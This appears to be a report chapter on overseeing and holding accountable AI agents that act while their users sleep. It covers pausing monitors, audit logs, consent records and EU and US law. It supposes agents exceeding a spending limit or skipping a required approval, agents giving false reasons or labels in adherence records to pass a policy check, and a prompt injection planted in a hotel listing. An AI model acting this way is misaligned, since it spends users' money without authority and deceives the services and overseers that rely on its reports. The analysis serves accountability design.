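A monitor that only sends alerts depends on someone being awake to read them. Suppose it detects at 03:10 that the traveler's agent is sending her details to unfamiliar hotels, and sends an alert to her silenced phone. If she reads it at 07:00, an agent acting 20 times a minute could have taken 4,600 more actions. If the monitor pauses the session before alerting her, the agent takes no further actions while she sleeps.

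The monitor or the host should therefore be able to pause an unattended agent without a person's help, but only someone who has looked at what happened should decide whether to resume it. The pause should also cover helpers and scheduled jobs, which might otherwise carry on. However, a pause triggered by a false alarm at 03:10 could lose her the $420 fare, or leave her with a canceled room and no replacement. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often.

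A company that runs agents overnight can put someone on call. That person needs access to the session, the authority to stop it and instructions for half-finished work. The traveler has no one on call, so her agent would stay paused until morning. Even when awake, she would judge some alerts poorly, because she wants the room and may be tempted to press "continue". If an alert concerns access to someone else's account or machine, the owner or whoever is responsible for its security should have a say before the agent resumes.

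## Records, law and responsibility

At 07:00 the traveler finds a seat on flight EX 218 in her name and a $420 charge on her card, and she doesn't remember approving either. The agent bought the seat shortly before 04:00 under the rule she wrote on Monday, after she slept through a request to pay $540 for the seat and a bag. If she disputes the charge, the airline, her bank and the company that runs the agent will need to know what she agreed to and whether the agent kept to it.

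### What a record must contain

Kasselman and colleagues require durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions and list seven items that audit events must record at a minimum. For the seat, the entries might look like this:

| Required item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Authenticated agent identifier | trip-agent |
| Person or system it acts for, if any | traveler-81 |
| Resource or tool | The airline's booking service |
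| Action requested and authorization decision | Buy one seat on EX 218 for $420; allowed |
| Time, and an identifier that links related records | Thursday 03:58, request 7731 |
| Condition of the agent's software, or risk level, that influenced the decision | No warnings |
| Any revocation or other corrective step, and its cause | None |

These entries identify the program, the person it acted for and the decision, but not who approved the purchase. "Allowed" could mean that the traveler tapped a notification, that her rule matched or that another language model agreed. A useful record would add:

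- the exact text of the rule in force at 03:58
- the $540 request, with the wording sent to her phone and the time it expired
- whether a person, ordinary code or a model made the decision
- the result, meaning the ticket and the amount charged

The second addition matters a lot here because her rule let the agent buy the seat without a bag only if she didn't reply to a question about the full price. If the agent never sent the question, it broke her rule, even though the price was under $500.

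No single party has all of these records. The airline has a record of the sale, the agent's host has a record of the tool calls, and another company has the hotel specialist's logs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain across services, which is possible only if the companies use matching identifiers and agree to share their records.

In AAuth, the person server keeps a log of each mission, but the log depends partly on what the agent reports. An agent can send an account of a local action to the server's audit endpoint, and Hardt recommends that it not wait for a reply. A missing entry may therefore mean either that the agent took no action or that it didn't report one. When the work is finished, the agent proposes a summary, and the mission counts as completed only once the person accepts it. That is a good time for her to compare the summary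 with her card statement.

#### Keeping the evidence long enough

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to put a hash of each entry into the next one. Anyone who changes an entry then has to recompute every later hash to hide the change. The log's operator could do that, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash or a trusted timestamp for comparison.

Signatures can also become harder to check over time. An AAuth signature shows that the sender held a particular private key when it made the request. But agents' keys are short-lived, and once the agent provider stops publishing a public key, nobody can look it up to verify the signature. Hardt recommends that services needing lasting evidence save the signed request, the public key, the result of the check and a trusted timestamp when they verify the signature.

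A case involving an Australian Medicare portal shows that evidence may be needed long after an AI agent acts. The agent acted in June 2026, its developer discovered the action in August, and the government received notice in September. A log kept for thirty days would have been gone before the developer started looking. Better logs might have led to earlier discovery, but the delay in notifying the government came after the discovery, so organizations also need a deadline for telling whoever the agent affected.

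Keeping every record forever can put privacy at risk. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate patient information, and they suggest layered records, role-based access, and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. The traveler's bank, for example, needs to see the price and her rule but not the rest of her mailbox. Kasselman and colleagues also want services to log an identifier or hash of each access token, because a thief could use a full token found in a log.

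### What a signature proves

Suppose the traveler had signed a payment mandate on Monday with a $500 limit. A valid signature shows that someone with access to her key signed that text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that she was holding the phone, that the screen displayed the same text, or that she understood it. It also can't show that the agent followed the mandate, because it was made before the agent acted. To check that, someone has to compare the mandate with the airline's receipt.

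*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a system that Kadaboina built at a consumer technology company to record which version of the terms of service each user had accepted, and when. Each record pointed to the exact text and to the user's previous acceptance. Kadaboina recalls that the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, though no published data supports the figure. The company could prove which terms users had accepted, but the users almost certainly hadn't read them.

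### Anumati and the terms of a service

When the traveler's agent uses a hotel site, it may also accept the site's terms on her behalf. Kadaboina argues that agents could do better than people here, because software can read every clause and check it again before each action. The proposal distinguishes proof of acceptance, which shows that a party agreed to a document, from proof of adherence, which is meant to show that the agent considered the relevant clause each time it acted. It works like this:

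1. The service publishes a numbered version of its policy in a form software can read. Each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation, and has a permanent identifier.
2. Before its first request, the agent submits a consent record. For every clause, it states whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
3. Before each action, the agent submits an "adherence event", which cites a clause, gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains the reason in plain language.
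4. If the policy changes, or the agent gets a different model, tools or settings, it has to consent again.

If the hotel site prohibits holding two rooms for the same guest, the specialist might record that clause, the fact that the traveler has no other room, and the conclusion that the booking is permitted. If the agent disputes a clause about sharing data, the site blocks the agent only from the functions that clause governs.

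Such a record would make disputes easier to investigate, but calling it "proof of adherence" overstates what it shows. In one comparison, Kadaboina lists the agent's understanding as "verified" and claims that the record proves compliance. But Kadaboina concedes in the discussion of limitations that the agent attests to its own understanding and that the model assumes good faith. The record proves only that the agent submitted a reason, which could be false or could be a plausible explanation that had little to do with why the agent acted.

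In Kadaboina's demonstration, a marketing agent asked a data-analysis agent to combine session data, first for "behavioural profiling" and then for "statistical analysis". The policy prohibited the first purpose, so the system denied that request and permitted the second. But the requesting agent supplied the label, so a dishonest agent could presumably have done the profiling by calling it "statistical analysis".

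In the stronger version, which Kadaboina calls delegated mode, the service evaluates each event and the agent must wait for permission. A hotel site could check its own bookings for a second room instead of relying on the agent to report it. The site still couldn't monitor what the agent later did with the data.

It is also unclear whose consent this is, because the agent fills in the consent record and the traveler may never see the terms. That seems fine for a rule about duplicate rooms. But if the terms let the site publish her reviews under her name, the agent should refer that clause to her, since her instruction to find a hotel hardly covers it. She should also have a copy of the records, because the proposal makes the service's copy authoritative and describes it as the service's legal protection.

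### One agent, one person

AAuth requires each agent to belong to exactly one person, so that every authorization decision can be traced to one accountable party. The rule also prevents anyone else from using that person's consent through the same agent.

The rule is awkward when a household shares an agent. Suppose the travel agent on the kitchen tablet belongs to the traveler, but her partner also gives it instructions. If he tells it to book a midnight flight, the record attributes the booking to her. The couple could avoid this under AAuth by each using their own instance of the same product, because AAuth defines an "agent" as one running instance with its own key. For a trip they take together, each instance would ask its own person for consent. This would be less convenient, but neither could spend the other's money through a shared identity.

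A company can satisfy the rule more easily, but the resulting record is less informative. The company itself can count as the person, and an administrator can authorize agents in advance. If a financial officer's agent reveals salaries in a chat channel, the record links the disclosure to the company. That may be enough for an outsider, but the company needs to know which employee asked the question and who gave the agent access, so its own logs should name them.

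If an agent belongs to one employee and that employee leaves, Hardt requires the person server to revoke the association and create a new one. This prevents a successor from inheriting the old employee's consent. The company should also review the agent's scheduled jobs then.

The hotel specialist needs an exception to the one-person rule because it serves many travelers. When it passes on a request that started with someone else's agent, it acts for the person named in the token it received. So the rule applies to the agent at the start of the chain, and a program in the middle can act for thousands of people.

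Hardt writes that the link to a person ensures an accountable party for "authorization decisions, audit, and liability". A protocol can help with the first two, which are technical matters. Liability depends on law and contracts, and a court may well decide that someone other than the person on record has to pay.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The law has separate rules for overseeing an AI system, using someone's personal data, and making a contract on that person's behalf, so a tap on "approve" can be relevant to one but not the others.

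The AI Act's current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies only to high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The required measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which puts the system on the market, can build measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it, to carry out.

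As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

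The last item is demanding for an agent, which may be halfway through replacing a booking when somebody stops it.

The traveler's agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review gives AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applications overnight is a much better candidate. Article 14 would require the employer's staff to be able to understand, monitor and stop it. It wouldn't require them to approve each rejection or ask the applicants for consent. (Confirmation by two people is required only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, with exceptions.)

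The article also leaves unclear whether somebody has to be awake while the agent works. A review at 09:00 is probably enough if the agent only ranks applications for a manager to read in the morning, but a right to override rejections at 09:00 is much less useful if the agent sends them at 03:10.

None of this applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Papers from early 2026, including Kadaboina's, give the old date of August 2, 2026.

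### Consent to data processing and authority to act

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information, and through a statement or another clear affirmative act. Silence doesn't count, so a hotel can't treat an unanswered notification as consent to use the traveler's health data. For a purchase, by contrast, she could tell the agent on Monday to go ahead if she didn't reply on Thursday, and her Monday instruction would be the affirmative act.

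| | Consent to data processing | Authority to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | May this organization use her data for this purpose? | May this agent do this on her behalf? |
| Example | The hotel stores her need for a wheelchair | The agent buys the $420 seat |
| Who relies on it | The organization that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) | The agent, and the business that deals with it |
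| Effect of withdrawal | The hotel must stop processing based on that consent, but its earlier processing remains lawful | The agent must stop buying, but the ticket she already has remains valid |

Under Article 7, a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove it. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. A service that obtained consent with one tap shouldn't require an email to the support desk to withdraw it. An agent can make withdrawal harder because the traveler may not know which companies received her data, so the log should list them.

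Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The airline needs the traveler's name to issue the ticket, so it can rely on its contract with her. If she ends the agent's authority, the airline doesn't have to delete the booking. If she withdraws consent to marketing emails, the agent can still buy from the airline. Software with a single "revoke" button should explain whether it ends the agent's authority, withdraws consent to data processing, or does both.

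Health information has stricter rules, and a hotel that relies on consent to record it needs explicit consent. "Sort out my trip" may give the agent broad authority to book things, but it is too vague to count as explicit consent to record a disability.

#### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

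Article 22 fairly clearly covers the overnight hiring agent if it rejects applicants without human involvement. The $420 purchase is harder to classify. It creates a contract, which is a legal effect, but the traveler chose the agent and wrote the rule it followed. Article 22 fits better when an organization makes an automated decision about someone than when a person's own software carries out their instruction.

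The AI Act and the GDPR would help the job applicant in different ways. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the employer's staff can intervene in the system, while Article 22 of the GDPR lets the rejected applicant demand that someone intervene in her case. An employer whose staff can stop the system could still violate the GDPR by ignoring her request.

### A contract nobody reviewed

The main US law on automated contracts, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), dates from 1999 and predates language models by two decades. It is a model law for states to enact. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. Proskauer also lists the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code as relevant.

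Minnesota's version of Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, provides that the parties' electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

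So if the traveler's agent and the airline's booking system agree on a $420 seat at 03:58, she can't escape the contract just because she was asleep. But Kadaboina goes too far in writing that contracts formed by electronic agents bind the human principal. Under Section 14, a contract "may be formed" without human review, but she could still object on other grounds, including that the agent's act doesn't count as hers.

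Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act, and a party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works. The airline could use the token, the signed request and her recorded rule as evidence. E-SIGN likewise accepts contracts formed by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

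The commentary to UETA describes an electronic agent as a tool and generally makes whoever uses a tool responsible for its results. It also notes that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and leaves courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A court could therefore treat a language model as a tool, but doesn't have to do so in every respect.

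#### If the agent pays $1,400

If the agent ignores the $500 limit and buys a $1,400 seat, Section 14 doesn't settle whether the traveler has to pay. The airline would argue that her agent had a valid token for purchases and that the airline couldn't have known about the limit. She would argue that she never authorized that price. Under general agency law, much may depend on what she led the airline to believe. If the airline had received a signed mandate with the $500 limit, or a token with structured details for a $420 seat, its argument would be weak.

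UETA's rule on errors, section 10, may not help a user much when her own agent makes the mistake. It lets an individual undo certain mistakes she makes when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct them. A typical case is someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website without a confirmation page. It is unclear whether a court would treat a mistake by the user's own agent as an error by the user. Businesses that want customers' agents to buy from them could offer a short cancellation period for such purchases, whether or not the law requires one.

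### Who should be responsible

Jenkins and colleagues argue that the problem isn't a complete absence of rules. Existing laws assign duties to particular roles, such as provider, deployer or data controller, and these don't map neatly onto an agent assembled from several companies' parts. One way to begin is to ask who controlled the step that failed:

| What went wrong | Who controlled that step | Evidence needed |
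| --- | --- | --- |
| The traveler regrets a $420 purchase that followed her rule | The traveler | The rule and the unanswered request |
| The agent's software ignores the $500 limit | The company that built or runs the agent | The rule and the tool call |
| An employer gives a travel agent unlimited access to a company card | The employer, as deployer | The administrator's grant |
| The airline charges $1,400 after an approval for $420 | The airline | The approved details and the charge |

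**The user.** The traveler chose the agent, set its instructions and benefits from it. If she could cancel any purchase by blaming her software, businesses would have good reason to refuse agents. But she can't inspect the model or the code that enforces her rule. Hardt acknowledges that a user's leverage over an agent's local actions is her choice of agent provider. That choice is a reason to hold the traveler to purchases within her rule, but a weak reason to make her pay for a defect she couldn't have found.

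The deployer is in a stronger position than an individual user. An employer that deploys an agent can limit its permissions, test it, assign someone to watch it and buy insurance. The employer also decides whether to save money by leaving nobody on call. But it can't fix the model and may know little about it. When a consumer subscribes to an AI travel agent, the deployer and the developer may be the same company.

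The argument for making the developer pay is that it can fix a fault for every user at once and often has the logs. Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product for no-fault liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. But the directive is aimed at harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and generally doesn't cover a purely financial loss like an unwanted fare. If developers were liable for every bad outcome, they might also ask users to confirm everything, which would protect developers on paper but make approval fatigue worse.

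The service is often the last party that can stop an action before it takes effect. An airline, for example, can check the amount, reject a revoked token and offer a cancellation period. It should bear the loss if it skips a check it could have made. But it usually can't see the traveler's private instructions to the agent, so it can't be expected to judge whether a valid $420 purchase was a good idea.

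A sensible arrangement would normally let the sale stand if the airline checked a valid authorization and stayed within it. The traveler could then recover the money from the company whose software exceeded her limit. Businesses could rely on the purchases agents make, and she wouldn't have to pay for someone else's fault. This works only if she can prove the fault, and the software company may have most of the evidence. It should therefore have to produce its logs, and if it can't, the uncertainty should count against it.

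Prompt injection is the hardest case because several parties could have prevented the harm. Suppose an attacker plants text in a hotel listing that makes the specialist agent book an expensive room. The attacker is to blame but may be impossible to find. The listing site could have removed the text, the specialist's developer could have required a check before payment, and the trip agent's developer could have set a lower limit. The traveler only asked for a room. It would be reasonable for the companies to refund her first and then divide the cost among themselves, since they have the logs and the contracts with each other, and she may not know that the specialist exists.
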